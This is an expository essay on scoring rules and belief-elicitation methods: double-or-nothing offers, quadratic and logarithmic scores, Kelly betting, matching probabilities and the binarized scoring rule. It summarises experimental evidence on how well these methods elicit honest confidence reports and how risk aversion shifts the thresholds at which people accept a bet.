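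De Finetti came to dislike the opponent's role in the betting test. Suppose you think the chance of rain is 0.6 but suspect that your opponent thinks it is 0.9. You could then price a bet that pays $1 if it rains at 85 cents, expecting your opponent to buy it, even though you value it at 60 cents. The price would reflect your guess about the opponent as well as your belief about the rain. A squared penalty involves no opponent, and it still penalizes inconsistent probabilities. Stating 0.6 for both rain and no rain gives a total penalty of 0.52 whatever the weather, while stating 0.5 for both gives 0.50. De Finetti proved that the two tests always agree about which sets of probabilities are consistent, and Schervish and colleagues extend the result to a wide class of strictly proper rules.

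### A scored number is a bundle of double-or-nothing offers

One can build a rule for scoring a stated probability out of gambles. Suppose a payer makes you ten offers on the same answer. Each has a prize of 10 cents if you are right, and the prices run from 0.5 to 9.5 cents in steps of 1 cent. If you refuse an offer, you keep its price, so these are double-or-nothing offers with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. If your confidence is 0.7, each offer has expected winnings of 7 cents, so you should accept the seven offers priced below that.

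| Offers accepted, cheapest first | Total price (cents) | Expected winnings (cents) | Expected gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 35 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 42 | 24 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 49 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | 20 |

Now let the thresholds fill the whole range from 0 to 1 evenly, with a price of *T* and a prize of 1 at each threshold *T*. Instead of going through endless offers, you state a number *q*, and the payer accepts on your behalf every offer with *T* below *q*. The average price of these offers is *q*/2, so together they cost *q*²/2. Their expected winnings are *pq*. Your expected gain is therefore

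*pq* − *q*²/2 = *p*²/2 − (*q* − *p*)²/2

which is largest when *q* = *p*. If you are right, you gain *q* − *q*²/2, which is the same as 1/2 − (1 − *q*)²/2. If you are wrong, you lose *q*²/2. These are Brier's squared penalties, halved, with a bonus of 1/2 for a right answer. One double-or-nothing offer is thus a single slice of the quadratic score, as people often call Brier's rule.

The bonus doesn't change which confidence is best to state, but it matters when people also choose the answer. With squared penalties alone, a person could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Under the bundle of offers, that person would earn nothing. Someone who honestly states a confidence of *p* expects to gain *p*²/2, which grows with *p*, so they do best by giving the answer they think is most likely.

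The derivation assumes people are risk-neutral, but a cautious person might state a lower number to hold fewer gambles. The payer can draw one threshold at random and settle only that offer, which gives the same incentives on average as settling every offer. Some methods that pay in chances of a prize work this way.

### Other weights, other scores

The thresholds don't have to be spread evenly. The payer could make some offers larger than others by giving each threshold *T* a weight, which multiplies both its price and its prize. Raising your stated number slightly past *q* adds the offers at threshold *q*, each with an expected gain of (*p* − *q*) times its weight. This is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it. Stating *p* therefore maximizes your expected gain whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. If a range of thresholds has no weight, every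 stated number in that range earns the same, and the score is proper but not strictly proper. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the ordinary double-or-nothing offer.

Mark Schervish proved the converse in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), and Gneiting and Raftery restate it. Under technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted bundle of this kind, apart from fixed amounts that depend only on the outcome. A payer who chooses between a double-or-nothing offer and a proper score is therefore choosing weights.

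The main alternative to even weights is 1/(*T*(1 − *T*)), which produces the logarithmic score. This score is easiest to derive as a penalty. People who are right lose the profit on the offers they refused, and people who are wrong lose the price of the offers they accepted. At threshold *T*, the weighted profit is (1 − *T*)/(*T*(1 − *T*)) = 1/*T*, and integrating from *q* to 1 gives −ln *q*. The weighted price is 1/(1 − *T*), and integrating from 0 to *q* gives −ln(1 − *q*).

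These weights are 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99, so the logarithmic score is very sensitive to differences between very high confidences. Its penalty for a wrong answer rises from 4.6 at a stated confidence of 0.99 to 6.9 at 0.999, while the squared penalty rises only from 0.98 to 0.998. At a stated confidence of 1 the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so paying people by this score requires limiting the confidences they may state. Both rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

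The choice of proper score can change who wins. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions and get 99 right. One states a confidence of 0.9 every time, and the other states 0.999999. The squared penalties total 1.80 for the first person and 1.00 for the second, so the second wins. The logarithmic penalties total 12.7 and 13.8, so the first wins. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable.

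Levinstein suggests choosing the weights according to the decisions people will base on the number. A fruit grower might light heaters when the chance of frost is above 0.1, while the organiser of an outdoor concert might cancel only when it is above 0.7. A bad forecast harms them only if it falls on the wrong side of their threshold. The weight at *T* should therefore reflect how often people face decisions with that threshold and how much is at stake.

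This seems to be the best argument for asking for a number, but it also shows when a number is unnecessary. A public weather forecast serves thousands of people with different thresholds, so the payer has good reason to spread the weights across many thresholds. A payer who only needs to know which image labels pass 0.8 should put all the weight on that threshold, which gives a double-or-nothing offer.

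### Why the size of a stake does not give the number

Fixing the odds and letting people choose how much to bet does not get a number from a risk-neutral person, even though Kant's bettor, who risks one ducat but not ten, seems to reveal more than someone who can only take or leave an offer. At even money, a person with confidence *p* who stakes *s* has an expected gain of *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = (2*p* − 1)*s*. If *p* is above 1/2, every extra cent staked raises the expected gain, so the person should stake everything they are allowed to, whether their confidence is 0.51 or 0.99.

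Repeating the bet shows how extreme this behaviour is. Someone with a confidence of 0.6 in each of ten independent even-money rounds, who stakes everything each time, multiplies their expected wealth by 1.2 per round, or by 1.2¹⁰ (about 6.19) over all ten. But they lose everything unless they win all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and leaves them with 1,024 times their starting wealth. By the same calculation, a risk-neutral worker with a confidence of 0.6 in each answer should answer all ten gold-standard questions under Shah and Zhou's multiplicative payment with a threshold of 1/2.

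Few people would bet like this with their savings. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead of expected wealth. Losing everything is then infinitely bad, so the gambler always holds something back. If they stake a fraction *f* of their wealth at even money, they maximise

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

When *p* is at least 1/2, the best fraction to stake is *f* = 2*p* − 1. At a confidence of 0.6 the gambler stakes 20%, and at 0.99 they stake 98%, so an observer can infer their confidence from the stake. In the ten-round example, a gambler who stakes 20% each round has an expected multiple of only 1.48, but finishes ahead about 63% of the time. The most likely result, six wins and four losses, leaves them with 22% more than they started with.

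When choosing a stake, Kelly's gambler faces the same problem as a risk-neutral person who states a probability and receives the logarithmic score. Staking a fraction 2*p* − 1 of wealth multiplies that wealth by 2*p* after a win and by 2(1 − *p*) after a loss. The logarithms of these multiples are ln *p* + ln 2 and ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2, which are the logarithmic scores for stating *p* plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice.

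In practice a payer can't rely on people to bet this way. Suppose a person does maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, has $1,000 in savings and receives 10 cents to bet with. They would like to stake about $200 at a confidence of 0.6 and about $20 at 0.51, so they stake all 10 cents either way. For small payments, the size of the stake again gives only one bit of information. The payer can fix this by handing out play money and paying people according to the logarithm of their final balance, but that is the logarithmic score again.

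The payer needs the odds to get worse as the stake goes up, as they do in the bundle of offers. The first offers cost almost nothing relative to the prize, and the last ones cost almost as much as the prize. The point at which a person stops buying shows their confidence.

### Certainty-based marking

Some examiners use a simple version with three certainty levels, called certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London. Students choose a level for each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks at levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6. If the student has probability *p* of being right, the expected marks are *p* at level 1, 4*p* − 2 at level 2 and 9*p* − 6 at level 3.

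| Confidence | Level 1 (+1 or 0) | Level 2 (+2 or −2) | Level 3 (+3 or −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

A student should choose level 1 below a confidence of 2/3, level 2 between 2/3 and 0.8, and level 3 above 0.8. The cut-offs come from two double-or-nothing bets. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, which is worthwhile when confidence is above 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one more mark or loses four more, which is worthwhile above 0.8. The same two bets appear in *BitBets*.

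Students never have to name a probability, and those who misjudge their own knowledge find out quickly. A student who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time expects to average 2.1 marks per question at level 3 and instead averages −0.6. At level 1, the same student would average +0.6.

Certainty-based marking does not elicit an honest "I don't know". A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so a student with no idea should still guess. The examiner learns that the student's confidence is below 2/3, but can't distinguish a blind guess from a reasonable hunch.

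### Payments between two forecasters

Squared penalties can also settle a disagreement between two people without anyone else paying. In an example from *Even Odds* (Garrabrant 2014), one person is 99% sure of a claim, another thinks it is 67% likely, and each is willing to risk up to $25. If they set the odds by averaging their probabilities, the second person could gain by claiming to be 98% sure. Garrabrant looks for stakes that make honest reporting the best strategy and give both people the same expected profit, each calculated from that person's own probability.

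If Alice thinks the claim is true with probability *p*, Bob thinks it is false with probability *q*, and *d* is the most either will risk, the solution is

Alice stakes *d*(*p*² − (1 − *q*)²), and Bob stakes *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²)

In the example *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.33, so Alice puts down $13.28 and Bob puts down $2.72. Each expects to gain $2.56, because Alice thinks she is nearly certain to win Bob's $2.72 and Bob thinks he has a one-in-three chance of winning her $13.28.

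A reader of the post found a simpler description, in which each person pays the other *d* times their own squared error. If the claim is true, Alice's error is 0.01 and Bob's is 0.33, so Alice pays a quarter of a cent and receives $2.72. Alice's number doesn't affect what she receives, so she controls only her own expected penalty, which she minimises by being honest. This deals with de Finetti's worry about opponents, because neither person chooses a side after seeing the other's number.

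The arrangement has limits. Other readers pointed out that honesty is no longer safe if people can lie about the most they are willing to risk, or if they can go on to make further bets with the money left over. One who tried it with a group reported that two people gave it up because the bets came out much smaller than they had expected. (Contests in which forecasters compete for a prize raise different problems, because there the aim is to beat the others.)

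### The case for a single offer when the aim is effort

Defenders of double-or-nothing payments rightly reply that a single offer can work much better than a full scoring rule when the payer also wants to reward effort.

The reply draws on a general picture of proper scores that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. The picture is a curve of an honest person's expected payment against their confidence *p*. For one double-or-nothing offer, the curve is two straight lines that meet at the threshold, because the person either keeps the sum or takes the gamble. For the bundle with even weights, the curve is *p*²/2, which bends equally everywhere. A score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards, and the weight at each threshold is the amount of bend there.

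Learning something moves a person's confidence up or down. If the curve is straight over the whole range of movement, the gains and losses cancel on average, so the person expects no extra payment from learning. If the curve bends upwards within that range, the person expects to earn more by learning. To reward learning, the payer should therefore put the bend where people's confidence is likely to move.

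*Optimization of Scoring Rules*, by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, proves this formally. In its basic model, the payer and the forecaster start with the same probability for an event. The forecaster then either does a fixed piece of work, which shifts their probability, or does nothing. The payment must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, whatever the forecast and outcome. The payer wants to maximize the difference between the expected payment with the work and without it. The best rule always puts the entire bend at the starting probability. Apart from amounts that depend only on the outcome, this rule is a double-or-nothing offer with its threshold at that probability.

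For example, suppose the starting probability of rain is 0.5, the work will move it to either 0.6 or 0.4, and the maximum payment is a dollar. Under the best rule, a single offer, the forecaster picks "rain" or "no rain" and gets a dollar if they are right. They expect 50 cents without the work and 60 cents with it, a gain of ten cents. Under a quadratic score, which pays a dollar minus the squared error, they expect 75 cents without the work and 76 cents with it, a gain of one cent. If the work moved the probability by only 0.01, it would add 1 cent to their expected pay under the single offer and a hundredth of a cent under the quadratic score.

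The advantage depends on knowing the forecaster's starting probability. Suppose it is really 0.8 and the work moves it to 0.7 or 0.9. The offer with a threshold of 1/2 gives no reason to work, because the forecaster will say "rain" either way. Moving the threshold to 0.8 makes the work worth about 6 cents. The quadratic score still gives 1 cent, as it would with any starting probability, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Li and colleagues prove that, by a worst-case measure, the quadratic score is within a factor of 32 of the best rule a payer could choose without knowing the starting probability. They also argue that a payer can estimate that probability from past data, such as the average grade on earlier assignments.

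A payer who uses the single offer can still ask for a probability by mixing in a very small amount of the quadratic score. This makes the rule strictly proper and barely changes the reward for work. But people then lose so little by stating the wrong probability that they may not take much care over it.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, change two of the assumptions. They limit only the expected payment to an honest forecaster, not the payment in every case, which allows the logarithmic score. Their payer knows only a set of possibilities for what the forecaster might learn, and wants the best reward for learning in the worst of them. If the set has only one possibility, the best curve for a yes-or-no event is again V-shaped, with its lowest point at the starting probability. If the set is finite, a curve made of straight pieces is enough, which for a yes-or-no event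 means a finite number of double-or-nothing offers.

The familiar quadratic and logarithmic scores can be best when forecasters can keep learning. Chen and Yu compare smooth rules in the limit of a long series of observations, where successive observations move the forecast less and less. The quadratic score is best when the payer knows little beyond how fast the movements shrink. The logarithmic score is best when the forecaster is estimating the chance that a coin lands heads from repeated tosses. A rule with a single bend would soon stop being useful here, since after many tosses the forecaster's probability may have settled far from the bend.

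Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study the same coin problem but ask how accurate the final forecast is. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert must forecast one toss tomorrow and can buy any number of practice tosses today at a small cost *c* each. Suppose the payer makes only one offer, with a threshold of 1/2. Once it is fairly clear which side the coin favours, more tosses will hardly ever change the expert's choice, so the expert stops buying them. The payer then knows, for example, that the coin favours heads, but not whether the chance of heads is 0.7 or 0.9.

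For scores that bend everywhere, Neyman and colleagues find a formula for the expert's average error when tosses are cheap. Let *R*″(*x*) be the amount of bend at probability *x*, after scaling the scores so that they cost the payer about the same on average. The average error is then proportional to

*c*^(1/4) × ∫ (*x*(1 − *x*)/*R*″(*x*))^(1/4) d*x*, taken from 0 to 1

Where a score has very little bend, the expert has little reason to refine a forecast, which makes the integral large. The rules that minimise the error are strictly proper, and Neyman and colleagues show that they are best even when the payer can also choose rules that are only proper. Among scores that bend everywhere, the choice matters less. For the two standard scores, the formula gives an average error about 7% smaller with the logarithmic score than with the quadratic one. The cost of information also has a weak effect,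 since tosses must become sixteen times cheaper to halve the error.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the payments reward different things. Li and colleagues want the forecaster to do one piece of work, and they don't count how precise the forecast is. Neyman and colleagues want the forecaster to keep working until the forecast is accurate. A teacher who wants students to read an essay before grading it is closer to the first case, and can reasonably use a single offer if the usual grade is known. An advertiser who wants to know how often people will choose one advertisement over another is closer to the second, and should ask for a number and score it.

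## The case for paying in chances of a prize

When a double-or-nothing offer is made in money, the payer can mistake a person's caution about risk for doubt about their answer. Suppose the value of money to a person grows with the square root of the amount, so 20 cents is worth only 1.41 times as much to them as 10 cents. If they can either keep 10 cents or risk it for 20, they will answer only when their confidence is above 1/1.41, or about 0.71, although the payer set the threshold at 1/2.

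Some economists and psychologists therefore fix a single prize and let the person's report change only the chance of winning it. Let *u*(prize) and *u*(nothing) be the value, or utility, of the two possible outcomes to the person. With a chance *w* of winning, their expected utility is

*u*(nothing) + *w* × (*u*(prize) − *u*(nothing))

The bracket is positive for anyone who wants the prize, so expected utility rises linearly with *w*. The shape of their utility curve between the two outcomes doesn't matter, because no payment falls there. A rule that gives people the highest overall chance of winning when they are honest is therefore incentive-compatible for both cautious people and gamblers. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on economic experiments, traces the idea to Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and 1971. Savage also suggested keeping the payments very small, which is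 close to Shah and Zhou's defence of paying in cents.

### No-loss gambling

The simplest version replaces the sure 10 cents in the double-or-nothing offer with an even chance of 20 cents. The person bets on either their own answer or a coin toss, and gets 20 cents if that bet wins. Someone with a confidence of 0.6 gives their answer a 60% chance of winning and the coin 50%, so even a very cautious person should bet on the answer. For any other threshold *T*, the payer replaces the coin with a ticket that wins with chance *T*.

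*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) used this choice to test whether people are aware of what they know. Thirty students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. After each judgement they picked one of two shuffled cards, one of which was marked with a sweet. They could try to win a sweet by betting on either their judgement or the card. They lost nothing if the bet failed, so Dienes and Seth called the method no-loss gambling. The students bet on their judgement 72% of the time, and were right in 75% of those cases. When they bet on the card, their judgement was still right 58% of the time, so they had some knowledge they were not aware of.

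Dienes and Seth also measured caution by asking how much each student would pay for a lottery ticket. In no-loss gambling, the correlation between caution and how well the bets separated right judgements from wrong ones was only 0.04. Caution did affect the results of another group, who staked sweets on their judgements. With thirty people, the standard formula gives a range of about −0.32 to 0.39 for the no-loss correlation, so caution may still have had a moderate effect there too. Dienes and Seth say they can rule out a correlation above 0.11, but that is too precise for a sample of this size.

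### Matching probabilities

One choice between an answer and a ticket gives the payer one bit of information. Matching probabilities is a way to get a number:

1. You state a number *q*, the lowest chance of winning for which you would swap a bet on your answer for a ticket.
2. A random draw picks a number *r* between 0 and 1.
3. If *r* is above *q*, you get a ticket that wins the prize with chance *r*. Otherwise you win the prize if your answer is right.

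Suppose your confidence is 0.7. The table shows your chance of winning for three possible reports and four possible draws.

| Number drawn | You state 0.5 | You state 0.7 | You state 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% (answer) | 70% (answer) | 70% (answer) |
| 0.60 | 60% (ticket) | 70% (answer) | 70% (answer) |
| 0.80 | 80% (ticket) | 80% (ticket) | 70% (answer) |
| 0.95 | 95% (ticket) | 95% (ticket) | 95% (ticket) |

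Stating 0.7 is at least as good as the other reports for every draw, and better for some. If all values of *r* are equally likely, your overall chance of winning is

*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = 1/2 + *p*²/2 − (*q* − *p*)²/2

which is 74.5% if you state 0.7 and 72.5% if you state 0.5 or 0.9. Apart from the added 1/2, this is the expected gain from the bundle of double-or-nothing offers that produces the quadratic score. The price of each offer is now a chance of the prize instead of a sum of money.

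The fixed prize is essential. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), describes an older procedure that uses a similar random draw but asks how much money a person would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if their answer is right. The person with square-root utility and a confidence of 0.7 would value that ticket at 49 cents. The draw gives them a reason to report that value honestly, but a payer who reads 49 cents as a confidence of 0.49 underestimates their confidence by 0.21.

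Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, credits David Grether with the first use of matching probabilities, in 1981, and Edi Karni with a formal study in 2009. Healy thinks experimenters make the method sound harder than it is, and recommends presenting it as a list of a hundred questions. The first question is whether the person would rather have $20 if the event happens or a 1% chance of $20. The chance rises by one percentage point with each question, up to 100%. The payer picks one question at random and pays according to the person's choice on it, so a lie can only leave the person with the option they like less. To save time, the person just states the percentage at which they would switch from betting on the event to taking the given chance.

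This argument assumes that people treat each question separately. In an experiment by Healy and Alexander Brown, people answered such questions truthfully when each appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when they saw them all in one list. Healy still prefers the list because asking a hundred separate questions is rarely practical.

People can also make the comparison without being paid. In the equivalent-bet test, someone who says they are 90% sure imagines winning the same prize either by being right or by drawing a winning ball from a bag where nine in ten balls win. If they would rather draw from the bag, they are less than 90% sure. They then change the number of winning balls until they are indifferent between the two bets. Healy's slides define a belief of *p* as this indifference. The test may help people who use percentages loosely, but it gives them no material reason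 to be careful or honest.

### The binarized scoring rule

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) score a stated probability instead. The person states *q*. Once the outcome is known, the payer calculates the squared error and draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the person wins the prize if the error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. The table shows these chances for someone whose confidence is 0.8.

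| Stated probability | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

An error of 0.1 in the stated number lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, compared with half a point under matching probabilities. Healy's slides show that no other rule of this kind provides a stronger incentive at its weakest point, because a chance of winning can't go below 0% or above 100%. The incentive is still small. With an $8 prize, the error costs 8 cents on average.

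The binarized rule also requires more reasoning than Healy's list. To see that an honest report gives them the best chance of the prize, people have to combine the two chances in each row, weighting them by their own confidence. With Healy's list, they only have to compare two ways of winning the same prize.

Matching probabilities also suit a payer who lets people choose their own answers. Under the binarized rule, someone who gives an absurd answer and states zero confidence in it is sure to win the prize, a weakness the rule shares with plain squared penalties. Under matching probabilities, that person has only a 50% chance of winning.

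### Comparing the methods

Schlag and colleagues point out that comparing these methods is difficult because nobody knows what a person truly believes. Experimenters need some other benchmark.

In the Paris experiment reported in *Confidence Measurement in the Light of Signal Detection Theory*, Gajdos, Massoni and Vergnaud showed students two circles of dots for about a second and asked which had more. They used a model of perception to predict, from each student's success rate, how confident an ideal observer with the same eyesight would be. Each student judged 100 pairs and reported their confidence in one of three ways, with 35 to 40 students per method. One group used matching probabilities, another chose from a menu of quadratic payments in money, and a third rated their confidence with no payment for the rating.

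Matching probabilities produced stated confidences closest to those the model predicted. The average distance, on a standard statistical measure, was 0.52 for matching, 0.81 for plain ratings and 0.86 for quadratic payments. Under quadratic payments, 40% of reports were at 100% confidence, while the model predicted 18%. Caution can't explain the excess, since it would push reports towards the middle. No method made people calibrated, and answers given with 100% confidence were right only about 84% of the time.

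The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other two methods. The menu of quadratic payments showed letters and sums of money with no mention of probability, so the display may have caused some of the difference. The slider for plain ratings started at 75%, and many students seem to have left it there. The matching group's slider also started at 75% but didn't have this effect, which suggests that payment at least got people to move it.

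Healy also reports an experiment in which Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2016) showed people some evidence and then compared their reports with the correct probability. Matching probabilities gave smaller errors than a quadratic rule, and the list version gave the smallest. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, Hao and Houser (2012) found that if enough participants were naive about the method, a "clock" version of matching probabilities gave more accurate beliefs than one in which people declared a number outright.

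### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

The most serious evidence against the binarized rule comes from an experiment in which participants knew the correct probability. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a randomly chosen urn would be red, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them to state that chance. An honest student only had to repeat the number. They told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but varied what else the students learned about the payment.

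| What the students learned | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the draw worked, in words only | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Each group had about 60 students. Those who saw the chances of winning made almost twice as many false reports as those who learned nothing more, and their false reports tended towards 50%. In a fifth group, where students learned their chance of winning only after each round, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

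The table of chances for the binarized rule may explain why. For a student who is 80% confident that the urn is red, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. That looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Some students said they had stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning either way. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, so the cause was apparently not the ordinary caution that the fixed prize is meant to neutralise. Some students may have miscalculated and others may have wanted to hedge. The calculator should help only with miscalculation, and it seems to have prevented some false reports but not most.

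To test the incentives alone, Danz and colleagues showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances without asking about beliefs. Participants knew the red chance would count with probability 0.2 or 0.3, but most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. This undermines the theory's central assumption that people will choose the highest overall chance of winning when they see it. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* later reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre, but did not test new people.

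Such a bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people add numbers and then state their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When participants were not shown their chances of winning the prize, men put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants were shown those chances.

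The problem does not seem to be specific to paying in chances. When Danz and colleagues ran the same comparison with quadratic payments in money, explaining the incentives also increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%. Healy's slides also show that every strictly proper score with smooth payments has the feature that tempted the students. For 0.8 to be the best report at a confidence of 0.8, a tiny step towards the middle must gain four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it loses if the event does. Changing the score therefore can't remove the temptation, but presenting the score as a list of choices might make the temptation less visible.

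### Simpler explanations, or none

Leaving out the numbers is the easiest remedy, and it worked in the experiment. Danz and colleagues hesitate to recommend it, because people are supposed to become more honest when they understand the incentives. Only one of the 60 students who were told nothing more asked for the payment details afterwards, so the good results in that group probably came more from the advice to be accurate than from the payment rule.

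In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy suggests explaining the list of choices in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, then having people type in a single number. The payer hides nothing, and people don't have to look at a hundred rows each time they answer.

Recent evidence from online participants is less encouraging for both methods. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and matching probabilities with simply asking people, without paying for accuracy. Both payment methods took more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking. Matching probabilities also reduced accuracy, though by less. People who were good at reasoning about probability made smaller errors than others with matching probabilities, but not with the binarized rule.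 According to 190 Research Blog's summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found matching difficult often tried harder and became more accurate.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If a decision depends only on whether someone's confidence is above 0.3, the payer can ask just that and increase the penalty for a wrong choice. No-loss gambling does this well for people whose confidence is far from the threshold. Someone with a confidence of 0.8 who chooses an even-chance ticket over betting on their answer lowers their chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Stating a confidence of 0.5 would lower it by 9 points under the binarized rule and 4.5 under matching probabilities.

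### The costs compared with double or nothing

A payer can explain a double-or-nothing offer in one sentence, and no-loss gambling is nearly as simple. Methods that elicit a number take longer to explain, and the explanation itself may do harm, based on evidence from Danz and colleagues.

Paying in chances also requires people to trust the random draw. Dienes and Seth let students shuffle the cards themselves, and Healy recommends a physical device such as a bingo cage, but an online worker has to take the payer's word. Suppose a worker with a confidence of 0.6 suspects that tickets win only three quarters as often as promised. A ticket with an advertised chance of 0.8 then seems only as good as a bet on their answer, so under matching probabilities they state 0.8. Distrust of the draw therefore makes people look more confident than they are. A worker who can keep 10 cents in cash doesn't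 need to trust a draw to know what they will get.

Some of these methods also pay well to people who know nothing. The next table gives an honest person's expected payment on yes-or-no questions, as a share of the maximum. The figures for multiplicative payment are for three gold-standard questions, a threshold of 1/2 and the same confidence on each question.

| Method | No idea | Confidence of 0.8 | Certain |
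|---|---|---|---|
| No-loss gambling with an even-chance ticket | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Matching probabilities | 62.5% | 82% | 100% |
| Binarized scoring rule | 75% | 84% | 100% |
| Multiplicative double or nothing | 12.5% | 51% | 100% |

A single double-or-nothing offer in money would have the same figures as no-loss gambling. Multiplicative payment pays less for ignorance because it combines several questions, and a payer could do the same with chances of a prize. In the example with three photographs of dogs, the payments of 10, 20, 40 and 80 cents would become chances of 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of winning 80 cents. The worker with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 would have a 27% chance of the prize by answering A and B, 22.5% by answering A alone and 21.6% by answering all three. Honesty would then be best even for a cautious worker, who might have stopped at A under the money version.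 But a worker who answered A and B would get no bonus 73% of the time, compared with 46% under the money version.

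## Whether a wager shows confidence or attitude to risk

A payer who makes double-or-nothing offers in money rather than in chances of a prize may mistake caution for doubt. The payer needs to know how far caution can move the threshold for accepting, and whether the threshold moves that far in practice.

### How far caution moves the threshold

Economists often describe a dislike of risk with the utility function *x*^(1−γ), where *x* is the payment and γ measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 the person is risk-neutral, and γ = 1/2 gives the square-root utility used earlier. Suppose the minimum payment is zero and the person holds a sum *s*. Skipping is worth *s*^(1−γ), and answering is worth *p* × (*s*/*T*)^(1−γ) on average, so they answer when

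*p* > *T*^(1−γ)

The sum *s* cancels out, so for this person a smaller stake doesn't help.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Actual cut-off when *T* = 0.5 | Actual cut-off when *T* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

As γ approaches 1, the cut-off approaches 1. When γ equals 1, the function is logarithmic and the person, like Kelly's gambler, never risks ending with nothing, so they answer only when certain.

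That extreme result assumes the payment is all the money the person has. If they also count other money *w*, the cut-off for someone with logarithmic utility is ln(1 + *s*/*w*) / ln(1 + *s*/(*Tw*)). For an offer to double 10 cents, it is 0.63 if they count another 10 cents, 0.52 if they count a dollar and 0.5002 if they count $100. A worker who takes their savings into account is therefore almost risk-neutral about small sums, while one who considers only the current task may be very cautious.

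Multiplicative payment is especially sensitive to this kind of caution. With a minimum of zero, each answer multiplies the worker's expected utility by *p*/*T*^(1−γ), so the cut-offs in the table apply to every question. The worker with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on dog photographs A, B and C should answer A and B, but with square-root utility they answer only A. Under additive payment with the same 80-cent maximum, the same cautious worker answers A and B, because they keep the 13.3 cents for skipping C even if their answers are wrong. Their cut-off for B is about 0.54, compared with 0.71 under multiplicative payment.

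Loss aversion also moves the threshold, but in a different way. Suppose a person gives losses λ times the weight of gains. An even-money wager of *s* is then worth *ps* − λ(1 − *p*)*s*, so they take it when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 2, the cut-off is 2/3. For a general threshold *T*, a right answer gains *s*(1/*T* − 1) and a wrong one loses *s*, so the cut-off is λ*T*/(1 − *T* + λ*T*), which is 0.89 when *T* = 0.8 and λ = 2. The stake again cancels out, and savings make no difference because the person compares the outcomes with what they hold now.

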